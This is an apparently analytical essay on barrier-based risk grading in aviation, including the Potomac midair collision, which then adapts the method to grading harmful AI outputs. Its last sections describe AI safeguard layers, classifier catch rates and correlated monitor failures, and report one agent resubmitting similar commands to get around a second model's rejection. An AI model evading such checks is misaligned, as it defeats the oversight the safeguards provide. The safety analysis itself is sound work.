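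The Albastar flight shows the same problem with luck. The 737 passed in front of the Embraer without anyone acting to separate them, so the distance between them depended on timing. An analyst who names providence as the stopping barrier gets a sum of 1 and a score of X1. The 737's TCAS was still working but gets no credit, because warning systems come before providence in the list. Naming the warning system instead would give X3 and a hundredth of the value, but TCAS did not stop anything. An ERC analyst can avoid this problem by rating the remaining barriers as "minimal".

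In effect, events are scored as if luck always came after every barrier. When luck stops an event before it reaches a working barrier, the score overstates how bad the event was.

The analyst must also decide which barrier a piece of equipment belongs to. In the example of the cigarette in the lavatory, suppose the smoking ban, the crew's watchfulness and the smoke detector all failed, but the fire-resistant container held. The container is part of the aircraft's design, so the analyst could count barrier 1 as the stopping barrier. Adding late recovery (the extinguisher) and the protections behind it gives a sum of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, which on a large airliner is X4, with a value of 100. But a container that confines a fire is also a protection in the ordinary sense, so the analyst could file it under barrier 7 instead. The extinguisher would then drop out as an earlier barrier, leaving a sum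 of 1 and a score of X1, with a value of 100,000.

The first reading is better, because the regulation's description of barrier 7 mentions only intangible barriers and providence, and a steel container is neither. Still, two careful analysts could agree on every fact of this event and reach results that differ by a factor of a thousand. It would help if national authorities agreed on a list of common equipment and which barrier each item belongs to.

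### What the weights imply

The European Commission developed the scheme with the Member States, EASA and a network of aviation safety analysts, and considered the need for compatibility with existing methods. The regulation does not explain why design has a weight of 5 and late recovery a weight of 1, and it cites no failure data or trial.

One can work out what the weights would mean if the values were proportional to the chance of an accident. Let *W* be the sum of the weights. Leaving the rounding aside, the value of an X event is

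10^(6 − *W*/2)

Two points of weight therefore divide the value by ten. On this reading, a barrier of weight *w* fails once in 10^(*w*/2) cases:

| Weight | Barriers | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late recovery, protections, low energy | About 1 in 3 |
| 2 | Planning, situational awareness | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Procedures, warning systems | About 1 in 32 |
| 5 | Design | About 1 in 316 |

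The regulation does not present the weights as failure rates, so it would be unfair to judge it by these figures. But their order looks plausible, because most people would trust a sound design more than a working alarm, and a working alarm more than a last-second swerve.

The problem is that each barrier has the same weight in every event. The regulation describes the model as assessing the number and strength of the barriers, but the analyst can only change the number. Situational awareness adds two points when a controller spots a conflict ten minutes ahead, and also when an airline pilot sees a microlight a few seconds before meeting it, if the analyst counts that as awareness. With the warning systems out of action, the microlight encounter then has a sum of 4 and scores X2. The analyst could call the sighting a late recovery instead, which gives X1 and is closer to the ARMS group's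 harsh view of the event, but that means choosing the label to get the desired score.

The scheme also has no label for a barrier that was present but weakened. If an exhausted crew has to respond to an alarm, the warning system scores either three points or none. On the Albastar flight, only one of the two aircraft could detect the other with TCAS, and the controllers' conflict alert was useless. These all belong to barrier 5 and share one label.

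Adding the weights has the same effect as multiplying failure rates, so it assumes that the barriers fail independently. An analyst who knows that a single fault disabled several barriers can mark each one as failed, which handles the worst cases. But the sum cannot represent partial overlap, where one barrier tends to miss what another has missed.

Rounding causes a smaller oddity, which is that losing one point lowers the score only when the sum is odd. If late recovery turns out to have been impossible, a sum of 10 falls to 9 and the score stays at 5. A sum of 5 falls to 4, which lowers the score, multiplies the value by ten and changes an X event from yellow to red. The analyst should therefore check low-weight barriers most carefully when the sum is odd.

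Even so, fixed weights have an advantage over the ERC's columns. Two analysts who give the barriers the same labels must reach the same score. If their scores differ, a third analyst can find exactly which labels they disagreed on. This makes the grades easier to compare and correct, but they can still be inaccurate, and a wrong weight would produce the same error in every country.

### Converting an ERC grade

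An authority that receives an ERC grade from an airline can ignore it and grade the event from scratch. If it instead converts a grade from the standard matrix, the European Commission requires direct conversion, which keeps only the airline's barrier rating. A figure in the 2021 regulation links the ERC's columns to the ERCS scores. The authority derives the severity letter from the type of occurrence and the aircraft's mass group, so direct conversion is impossible if the report lacks either.

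The risk index itself is not used, so the changes some airlines have made to the numbers in their matrix do not matter as long as the authority knows which column the analyst chose. The authority can work out the column from the index alone if the numbers are standard; otherwise, the airline must also report its barrier rating. If the matrix has a different shape, the authority can use a manual procedure that restates the airline's assessment in terms of the eight barriers, or any other method that produces an equivalent result.

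Four columns hold less information than ten scores. An ERC analyst might reasonably choose "minimal" both for a conflict that TCAS resolved at the last moment and for one that a pilot resolved by a late swerve. If the two are graded directly with the later barriers intact, the first is X3 and the second is X1, a hundredfold difference in value. The conversion cannot recover that difference because it starts from the same column for both. The same problem arises with "not effective", which can mean a lucky escape or a crash, although the rest of the report will show which it was.

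Direct conversion saves time and treats all airlines alike, which makes it a reasonable tradeoff for the many routine reports. For an event near the top of the scale, the authority should return to the report and label the barriers itself.

### Converting a grade from the Risk Analysis Tool

The other direct conversion applies to grades from the RAT, a tool EUROCONTROL designed for use after an investigation. The RAT severity grade has two main parts.

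One is the risk of collision, which depends on how far apart the aircraft stayed and how fast they were closing. The analyst expresses the distance as a share of the required minimum and uses the better of the horizontal and vertical figures, since either separation is enough to keep the aircraft apart. The Albastar flight was at the same level as the Embraer and kept 2.6 of the required 5 nautical miles, so its figure would be 52%. The ERC and the ERCS do not measure distance.

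The other part is controllability, or how much control the controllers and pilots had over the situation. The analyst scores whether the controllers detected the conflict, made a plan and carried it out, and then how well the warnings and the recovery worked. If the controllers never detected the conflict, the analyst must record that there was no plan and no execution. This rule builds in a dependence between barriers that the ERCS leaves to the analyst.

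The RAT also accounts for luck under controllability. Under its guidance, the analyst considers how much "luck or providence" had "saved the day". Two aircraft that pass at a given distance because a controller planned it get a better grade than two that pass at the same distance by chance. Luck therefore counts against the event in the RAT, but slightly in its favour in the ERCS.

The tool grades each air traffic incident with a letter. The letters correspond to the categories listed in *Risk Assessment of Incidents and ATM Specific Occurrences*: serious (A), major (B), significant (C), no effect (E) and not determined (D). A second figure in the 2021 regulation shows how to convert A, B, C and E into ERCS scores, provided the grade covers both the air traffic service and the aircraft. A grade for the air traffic service alone needs manual conversion, and grades for technical failures of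 air traffic systems cannot be converted.

The conversion has no counterpart for D, the class an air traffic service assigns when it has too few facts to determine severity. The authority must still classify the event under ERCS, so its analyst has to label the barriers from the same incomplete facts.

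## What authorities do with the grades and how far they can be trusted

Authorities use the grades mainly to decide which kinds of accident deserve attention first. Fatal accidents are far too rare to rank ten accident types by counts alone. European operators had three fatal accidents in 2024, with three deaths, according to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025).

### Rankings by summed scores

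EASA began ranking accident types by their summed ERCS scores in its 2018 safety review. Werfelman reports that runway excursions and aircraft upsets had the highest totals for airlines and business aircraft for 2013–2017.

Airlines had 114 accidents and serious incidents in 2017, down from 125 the year before, but EASA put 103 of the 114 in its higher-risk group, the most in any of the five years. The grouping was coarse and did little to sort events by risk, since about nine in ten fell in the higher-risk group.

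Summing risk scores can also change which accident type ranks first. Ground damage was the most common type among airport and ground-handling accidents and serious incidents in 2015–2017. EASA had not yet fully applied the ERCS in that area, but the highest severity letter the scheme allows for ground damage is M. At the same barrier score, ten M events add up to the same risk score as one possible collision between large airliners.

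According to AIN, the key risk areas in EASA's 2025 review are aircraft upset, airborne collision and runway collision. Both kinds of collision were lower on the 2018 list. This may reflect a real change, but the two reviews may also cover different flights and events. In the foreword to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025*, executive director Florian Guillermet calls the methodology "still quite new" and the data limited, though good enough to point to the higher-risk areas.

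Werfelman describes how EASA uses the totals to choose areas for in-depth analysis. Experts then consider how exposed flights are to the hazard, how well existing controls work and how much the planned measures should help. This step is needed because the totals overlap. If an event involved both poor monitoring and icing, its score counts towards both safety issues, so solving one issue would not remove all the risk counted in that issue's total.

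The Australian Transport Safety Bureau gives each occurrence an event risk classification, and the country's aviation regulator, CASA, publishes the results as shares instead of sums in *Occurrence types* (2024). At aerodromes in Class C airspace, 6% of occurrences were medium or high risk, compared with 14% in Class D, where controllers separate fewer of the aircraft from one another. The figures date from October 2024, but CASA does not state the period they cover. The leading types were loss of separation, bird strikes and taxiing collisions in Class C, and runway incursions, runway excursions and near collisions in Class D.

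The percentages are shares of reports, not of flights, so they do not show that Class D aerodromes are more than twice as dangerous as Class C aerodromes. Reporting more small events lowers a share, although it would raise a sum. For example, if staff at the Class C aerodromes doubled their reports by adding harmless bird strikes, the 6% would fall to 3%.

### How the UK Airprox Board uses barriers

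The UK Airprox Board examines encounters in which a pilot or controller thought that two aircraft had come dangerously close. According to its *Airprox barrier assessment*, the Board assesses nine barriers against a mid-air collision. For each one, it uses short descriptions to help judge how far the barrier was available and how well the people involved used it. The *2019 airprox barrier assessment guide*, for example, distinguishes between pilots and controllers complying with procedures fully, partially or not at all.

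In the resulting chart, the length of each bar shows the barrier's general importance and its colour shows how effective the barrier was that day. A group of experienced pilots and controllers set the lengths by judgement. They gave see-and-avoid, the pilots' own lookout, 5% of the total in controlled airspace and 20% in uncontrolled airspace. The nine shares must add up to 100%, so where controllers contribute less, the other barriers make up more of the total even if they work no better.

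The chart can show details that the ERCS loses by giving each barrier a single label. For example, if only one of two aircraft has a collision-warning system, the Board can mark that barrier as partially available but fully effective, provided the pilot who got the warning acted on it in time.

The UK Airprox Board keeps the chart separate from its risk rating. Its *Contributory factors and risk ratings* says the rating is based on what happened, not on what might have happened. The ERC does the opposite. The Board would presumably give two aircraft that cross unseen 30 metres apart a worse rating than two that cross a kilometre apart, even if no barriers remained in either case.

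The Board revised its barrier assessment in 2017 and 2019 and warns that results from different years are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to an airline that plots a trend across a change in its index values or colour bands.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was following a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath, and closer if it flew further out over the river.

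Several databases already contained evidence of the danger. The final accident report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives these figures for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Encounters | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
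| Radar data | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| Radar data, two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | Within 500 feet | 348 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | Close calls | 85 |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near-collisions. Controllers often let a helicopter pilot keep clear of a jet by sight, and radar data don't show when a pilot has agreed to do so. But the reports alone would have been a very incomplete record, because they described only about 18 close calls a year, while radar showed about 390 encounters a month.

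The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a tool for finding risky encounters automatically. It calculated an index from how close two aircraft were, how close they would get and how fast they were converging, then passed the worst cases to human reviewers. The tool flagged 874 cases around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. According to the NTSB, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. An FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers might disagree about whether a case was a possible collision.

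This was a failure to grade, because the tool measured distance and speed but not the remaining barriers. An encounter can comply with every rule while depending entirely on one pilot's eyesight. In 2022 the FAA introduced a barrier analysis review that might have shown this dependence, but withdrew it for revision after three months. It had still not introduced the revised version nationwide when the NTSB reported in January 2026.

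The FAA's broader statistics were falsely reassuring because TCAS suppresses its instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, fewer than the national average of 21.7. But jets lacked this barrier on the last part of the approach, so conflicts there did not add to the count. On the night of the collision, the jet's crew received a spoken traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact but no instruction to manoeuvre.

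The FAA also failed to act, starting long before the automatic tool flagged those cases. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the helicopter route and later proposed marking the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did not move the route, and it rejected the markings because its charts used "hotspots" only for ground traffic. It removed the section of route beside the airport on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

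As a rough calculation, suppose an analyst had used the ERC to grade the 85 closest radar encounters, with a mid-air collision as the possible outcome, and had rated the remaining barriers "minimal" because so much depended on the pilots' lookout. The sum would have been 85 × 502 = 42,670, about the same as seventeen events at the maximum of 2500, which would have been hard to overlook. But if the analyst had included all 15,214 encounters and rated the barriers "effective" in each, the sum would have been 760,700, almost eighteen times as high. The total depends heavily on what counts as an event, so somebody has to define that before grading starts.

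The FAA had no objective definition of a close encounter. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The NTSB has recommended an objective definition and a public database of these encounters.

Better grades might not have led the FAA to move the route, because the controllers had identified the problem without them. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review its routes and data and its failure to act on recommendations. A high total might have strengthened the controllers' case, but someone with authority over the route would still have had to accept it.

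### Whether analysts agree

The FAA reviewers' differing judgements raise the question of how consistent any method can be when people assign the grade. Karanikas and Kaspers found only low to moderate agreement among accident investigators. *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, by Carvalho and Melo, gives more detailed figures, but for workplace risk matrices rather than the ERC or the ERCS.

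Carvalho and Melo gave 44 analysts the same descriptions, pictures and videos of six risky situations in an airbag factory, such as noise, crushing and being hit by a fork-lift truck. Each analyst graded every situation with four matrix methods, and 39 of them repeated the grading five months later. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and treated 0.6 as the lowest acceptable value.

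| Comparison of risk levels | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Different analysts, same method | 0 to just under 0.3 |
| Same analyst, five months apart | 0.2 to just under 0.6 |

The analysts did not even agree well with their own earlier grades. Practical experience and expertise in the methods made no relevant difference.

Raters agreed more on severity, with an alpha between 0.25 and 0.5. In some situations more than 80% of the severity ratings agreed, but alpha can still be low when nearly everyone chooses the same class, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. Agreement was slightly lower on the scales for likelihood and on one for "procedures and safety conditions".

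The ERC leaves out frequency, one of the scales on which analysts agreed least. But its barrier columns are closer to "procedures and safety conditions" than to severity, so analysts may agree poorly on them too. Carvalho and Melo suggest that clear descriptions increase agreement, which favours written guidance like the Airprox Board's. An airline can run a small version of the test by having several analysts separately grade the same twenty old reports, then regrade them some months later.

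### When different accidents give the same colour

Disagreement about the accident outcome would matter less if the event got the same colour anyway. The ERC matrix allows a test of this. Suppose an airline colours index values of 500 and above red, those from 20 to 102 yellow, and lower values green. Two analysts agree on the barrier rating but choose neighbouring rows:

| Rows chosen | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
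|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or major | 2 or 10: same | 4 or 21: different | 20 or 101: same | 100 or 500: different |
| Major or catastrophic | 10 or 50: different | 21 or 102: same | 101 or 502: different | 500 or 2500: same |

The colour changes in four of the eight cases, so choosing a different row is not harmless in itself.

In practice, though, analysts who choose different accidents should also rate the barriers differently, because more usually has to go wrong before a worse accident happens. If the worse accident is one row up and its barriers are one column better, the two changes nearly cancel out, since most steps in the matrix change the score by a factor of about five. A minor accident that only luck prevented scores 100, a major one with minimal barriers 101 and a catastrophic one with limited barriers 102. The same shift turns 500 into 502 and 20 into 21. Moving into the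 "effective" column breaks the pattern, as when 21 becomes 50, but the colour still stays the same with these bands.

The kite on the approach fits this pattern, since its two possible scores, 20 and 50, are both yellow.

The colour is therefore fairly stable if each analyst rates the barriers against the accident they chose, but not if analysts disagree about whether an accident was possible at all. The hydraulic failure, for instance, is green if it scores 1 in the bottom row and yellow if it scores 50 as a possible crash.

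### Accidents without a line of barriers

In its 2024 review of the ERC, ICAO listed simplicity, international recognition and broad compatibility with its own manual among the method's strengths. It accepted that organisations need a separate method for future risks, but concluded that the gain in consistency was worth the extra work. In its April 2026 comparison of methods, however, ICAO said that different users will inevitably reach different conclusions with any method, and that unanimous results might even be a sign of groupthink. The airbag study supports this later, more cautious view.

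The 2026 comparison also criticises risk matrices for sometimes giving a smaller risk the higher rating. The ERC can do this too. For example, a possible crash with three deaths, where the remaining barriers fail once in 1,000 cases, has 0.003 expected deaths. A possible accident with two deaths, where the barriers fail once in 50 cases, has 0.04, about thirteen times as many. If the analyst rates the barriers "effective" for the crash and "limited" for the other accident, the crash scores 50 and the other accident only 21.

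ICAO then judges how useful each method is for simple, complicated and complex systems. A clock is simple, a jet engine is complicated, and an airline's maintenance facility is complex because people there adapt and interact in unpredictable ways.

| Method | Simple | Complicated | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Useful | Depends on use | Clear limitations |
| ARMS methods | Useful | Useful | Depends on use |
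| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Depends on use | Useful | Useful |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Depends on use | Useful | Useful |

STPA identifies ways control over a whole system can be lost, and FRAM examines how normal variations in everyday work combine. ICAO does not intend the ratings as endorsements. It rates the ERC and SIRA jointly, so the table does not show how the ERC would do alone.

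The ARMS methods work less well in complex systems because they use a linear model, in which one barrier fails after another. ICAO describes a case that does not fit this model. An engine protection system was meant to prevent dangers such as one engine pushing forward while the other was in reverse. On two landings, two years apart, it shut down both engines while the aircraft was slowing on the runway. No part had failed, and the pilots had broken no rule. An ERC analyst could still grade such a landing, perhaps as a possible overrun with effective barriers, but would find no failed barrier to explain it, because the protection system itself had caused the event.

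This kind of gap can be large. When an aircraft manufacturer designed a smoke control system, it identified 43 safety requirements and found 16 of them only by analyzing the whole system.

ICAO also considers whether a method makes its users notice working practices that drift over time and weaken the defences, and finds that the ARMS methods do not. The Washington tower is an example of such drift. Its operations manager testified that controllers routinely coped with tightly spaced traffic by "making it work", and the NTSB found that this had become normal. An analyst grading one encounter might reasonably have noted an attentive controller and two crews looking out. The analyst would have needed to look at many encounters to see the growing dependence on the pilots' eyesight.

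The best defence of the ERC is that a quick screening doesn't need to model the whole system. An analyst with a brief report and a day or two to assess it can't do an analysis that requires detailed knowledge of how the organisation works. STPA also isn't meant to quantify risk, so it would not help sort several hundred reports by urgency. ICAO warns that an overly complex method strains limited resources for a questionable return.

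This defence is convincing for the events that the screening selects, because investigators can then study them with better tools. It is weaker for events that stay green, since nobody may look at them again. An airline can reduce this risk with little effort by recording which barrier stopped the escalation in every event, including the green ones, and counting how often each barrier appears. If one barrier keeps recurring, the airline should examine how much it depends on that barrier, even if no single event scored highly.

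## Setting out the possible harm and the safeguards for an AI output

ICAO cautions that the ARMS group did not design the ERC for industries other than aviation or envisage its use there. Even an air traffic control unit needs a barrier model adapted to its own work before it can use the method. An AI developer that wanted to grade a harmful output would first have to decide what counts as an event and as an accident, then list the barriers between them and find out how well each one works.

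### What already exists for AI

No published method appears to grade AI events by the safeguards that remained, though the two closest papers cover parts of the task. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights each incident by severity and adds up the weights, much as an airline adds up ERC indices. But two incidents of equal severity count equally, even if strong safeguards remained in one and none in the other. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites aviation's practice of investigating near misses without assigning blame as a tested answer to a problem that AI governance now faces.

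Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that mature high-risk industries watch for near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also list as unsolved the questions of when an AI incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. A grader has to decide first what counts as one event, because the total depends heavily on that choice, as the radar data from Washington showed. For a chat, it seems sensible to treat one user's attempt to get a particular piece of help as one event, including any rewording after a refusal. For an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use other software, the event could be one assigned task.

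### From a harmful text to an accident

Two invented events show what the grader has to decide. In the first, a chat user asks why an experiment with a dangerous respiratory virus keeps failing, and the model writes usable advice. In the second, a company employee asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent writes a command that would delete the customer database.

Harmful text is an intermediate state, like an unairworthy aircraft that has left the hangar, because text alone injures nobody. It is unsuitable as the accident outcome for the same reasons as the aircraft, even though developers' filters look for it.

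The accident should therefore be something that happens to people or property. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, gives a usable list: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Violations of rights would need a separate scale, because the ERC's rows measure only injury and damage.

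The virus advice could lead to at least two accidents. The user might become infected and die, which belongs in the major row, or might release the virus and kill many people, which is catastrophic. If both are credible, the analyst grades each separately, as with the kite. Judging whether they are credible is harder, because the analyst rarely knows who the user is, whereas an airline knows who was flying. A scientist in a licensed laboratory could ask the same question for a good reason, and then there may be no credible route to a deliberate release. The analyst therefore has to record an assumption about the user's intentions and check whether a different assumption would change the row.

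For the agent, the accident is closer and easier to name: the company permanently loses its customer data. The ERC has no threshold for lost data, so the developer has to add one. The right-hand column below shows one possibility.

| Row | Harm to people, as in the ERC | Possible threshold for data and services |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Three or more deaths | Loss that destroys an organisation or stops a vital public service |
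| Major | One or two deaths, or several serious injuries | Loss of data that an organisation needs in order to operate |
| Minor | Minor injuries | Loss of a few days' work |
| No accident outcome | No injury possible | Deletion of files that nobody needs |

The customer database probably belongs in the major row. The company's backups are a barrier, so they belong in the column. Moving the database to a lower row because of them would repeat the mistake in the ARMS group's hydraulic example.

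An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used much higher thresholds, tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. If a developer used these figures for its top row, the scale would suit disasters, but nearly all the developer's events would fall into the lower rows.

### The safeguards in order

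The table lists the safeguards that could stand between each output and its accident.

| Safeguard | Virus advice in a chat | Deletion command from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines to help | The model avoids the command or asks first |
| Input filter | A classifier flags the request | Little help, because the request was harmless |
| Output filter | A classifier blocks the answer | A second model reviews the command before it runs |
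| Human approval or limited permissions | Only vetted organisations get restricted help | The user must confirm, or the agent's account cannot delete the database |
| Account monitoring | The developer restricts or bans the account | A monitor pauses the agent |
| Obstacles outside the system | Controls on pathogens and laboratory supplies | Backups |

The order is approximate. An input filter can act before the model has written anything, and vetting takes place before the conversation starts.

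OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's safety report on a model released that September, describes how several of these layers work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In another system, a fast classifier scans the conversation for anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block it.

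In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that when a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model. The user may still get an answer, but from a model that knows less about biology. For grading, the replacement model is therefore another barrier, with its own training and limits.

Account monitoring comes later and covers many exchanges. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer because it assumes that a malicious user would need repeated help tailored to each problem. If so, each new request gives the filters another chance to block the user, and a pattern of requests can lead to a ban. But the grade depends on this assumption, because if the user had already solved every problem but one, a ban after the last answer would come too late.

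There is less time to stop harm when the AI is an agent. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause the agent, but the two run at the same time, so harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Such a monitor is a weak barrier against a command that deletes a database in seconds, although it may prevent the agent's next mistake. ICAO uses the term "undesirable operational state" for the point after which only recovery measures can prevent an accident. The agent reaches this point as soon as the command runs, and a backup is then almost the only means of recovery. The user with the virus advice reaches it on receiving the text, but may still need weeks of work and materials that are hard to obtain to cause harm.

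### Which obstacles are barriers and which are luck

Under the ARMS definition, only something that somebody designed or trained for counts as a barrier. Laws that restrict access to pathogens and suppliers' checks on orders are therefore barriers. If a user reads the advice but never acts on it, that counts as luck, whether the reason is boredom, fear or a change of mind.

Lack of skill is a less clear case. A user's clumsiness in the laboratory does not count as a barrier, because nobody designed it as one. The analyst usually does not know about it. If they do, it is one of the circumstances of the event, like the summer weather in which the faulty ice protection could do no harm, and it can affect which accident is credible.

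The same distinction between barriers and luck applies to the agent. A scheduled backup that staff have tested is a barrier, while a copy that a colleague happened to leave on a laptop is luck. If the agent had no permission to delete the database, that counts as a barrier only if an administrator withheld the permission, not if nobody had finished setting up the agent's account.

Existing records tend to mix cases where luck prevented harm with cases where a safeguard did. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), this public database includes "near harm" events, in which an AI system would have caused harm if not for other factors in its environment. One of its examples is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The lack of injuries could be due to luck, such as an empty junction, or to a trained response, such as another driver braking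 quickly.

### Catch rates and how developers measured them

Developers publish some figures on their safeguards, though each comes from a test with its own rules. The table shows results for biology and cybersecurity from two 2026 OpenAI reports.

| What the test covered | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal alone, GPT-6 Astra | Severe biology requests | Safety score of 0.998 out of 1 |
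| Trained refusal alone, GPT-6 Astra | Biology requests with both good and harmful uses | Safety score of 0.970 out of 1 |
| Monitoring system, GPT-5.6 models | Difficult biology cases | Flagged 94.8% |
| Monitoring system, GPT-5.6 models | Difficult cybersecurity cases | Flagged 80.6% |
| Safeguarded configuration, GPT-6 Astra | Biology requests that outside testers thought it should refuse | Refused 82.9% |

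The monitoring figures come from a deliberately hard test. OpenAI combined borderline cases from real use, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. Experts then checked them. The system might do better on ordinary harmful requests, which are often more obvious.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran the outside test. Its 82.9% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.998, because SecureBio used different requests and decided for itself which ones deserved a refusal. It also counted an answer as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it did not really help. The requests that got through can vary a good deal in how dangerous they were. If an analyst read both results as failure rates, OpenAI's would give an estimate of 2 in 1,000 and SecureBio's would give 171 in 1,000. The analyst should use the test whose cases most resemble the event and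 treat the result as a rough guide to the column.

Stricter filters also block more harmless work. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 with a wide safety margin and accepts that they block some benign uses. A block therefore doesn't prove that anything dangerous happened. Before grading a blocked output, the analyst should check whether it could have contributed to an accident. If it could not have, it belongs in the bottom row.

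OpenAI measured unintended outcomes from agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
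| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal and the newer one only slightly. It is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because it works only if the model follows it. An agent that misjudges a command as harmless may not ask. A permission enforced by the server doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, so it should be given more weight. The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging but don't prove that the failure rate is zero.

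A blocked command may not end the event either. In another OpenAI test, after a second model had rejected a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The analyst should therefore check what the agent did after the block before deciding which safeguard stopped the escalation.

The evidence on account monitoring comes mostly from its successes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved biological misuse. These cases show that account monitoring can work, but not how many operations it missed.

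None of these rates applies to a safeguard that was switched off. Anthropic has classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. An analyst who graded one of those chats from the published list of safeguards would have counted a filter that was not running, just as one might count an aircraft's collision-avoidance system when it was out of service.

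### Filters that may fail together

Several safeguards on the list are themselves AI models, so they may share weaknesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the second, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

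Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did models with the same architecture where the researchers could compare it. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying a filter from another supplier therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of those of the model it checks.

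These percentages do not apply directly to filters. A filter that can only allow or block has one way to be wrong about a harmful text, so two filters that both fail always give the same wrong answer. The analyst needs to know how often one filter misses a harmful text that the other has missed, which the agreement rate does not measure. In a more relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. An output filter could overlook a harmful answer for the same reason, although the experiment tested knowledge, not harmfulness.

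OpenAI's 2026 figures for the GPT-5.6 monitoring system give a more direct hint that different checks can miss the same cases. In biology, the system flagged 87.7% of prompts and 89.7% of the model's outputs. If both figures covered the same cases and the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of cases (0.123 × 0.103). The system as a whole missed 5.2%, four times as many. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 5.1%, but the system missed 19.4%. OpenAI does not say whether the figures cover the same cases, so these gaps do not measure the overlap, but they are a good reason not to multiply the two miss rates.

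An analyst should count the system's two stages as one barrier. The reasoning model examines only what the first-stage classifier has flagged, so a miss at either stage lets harmful content through. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful content that reached it, the pair would catch about 90%. The same system checks both prompts and answers, so an input filter and an output filter of this kind also share equipment.

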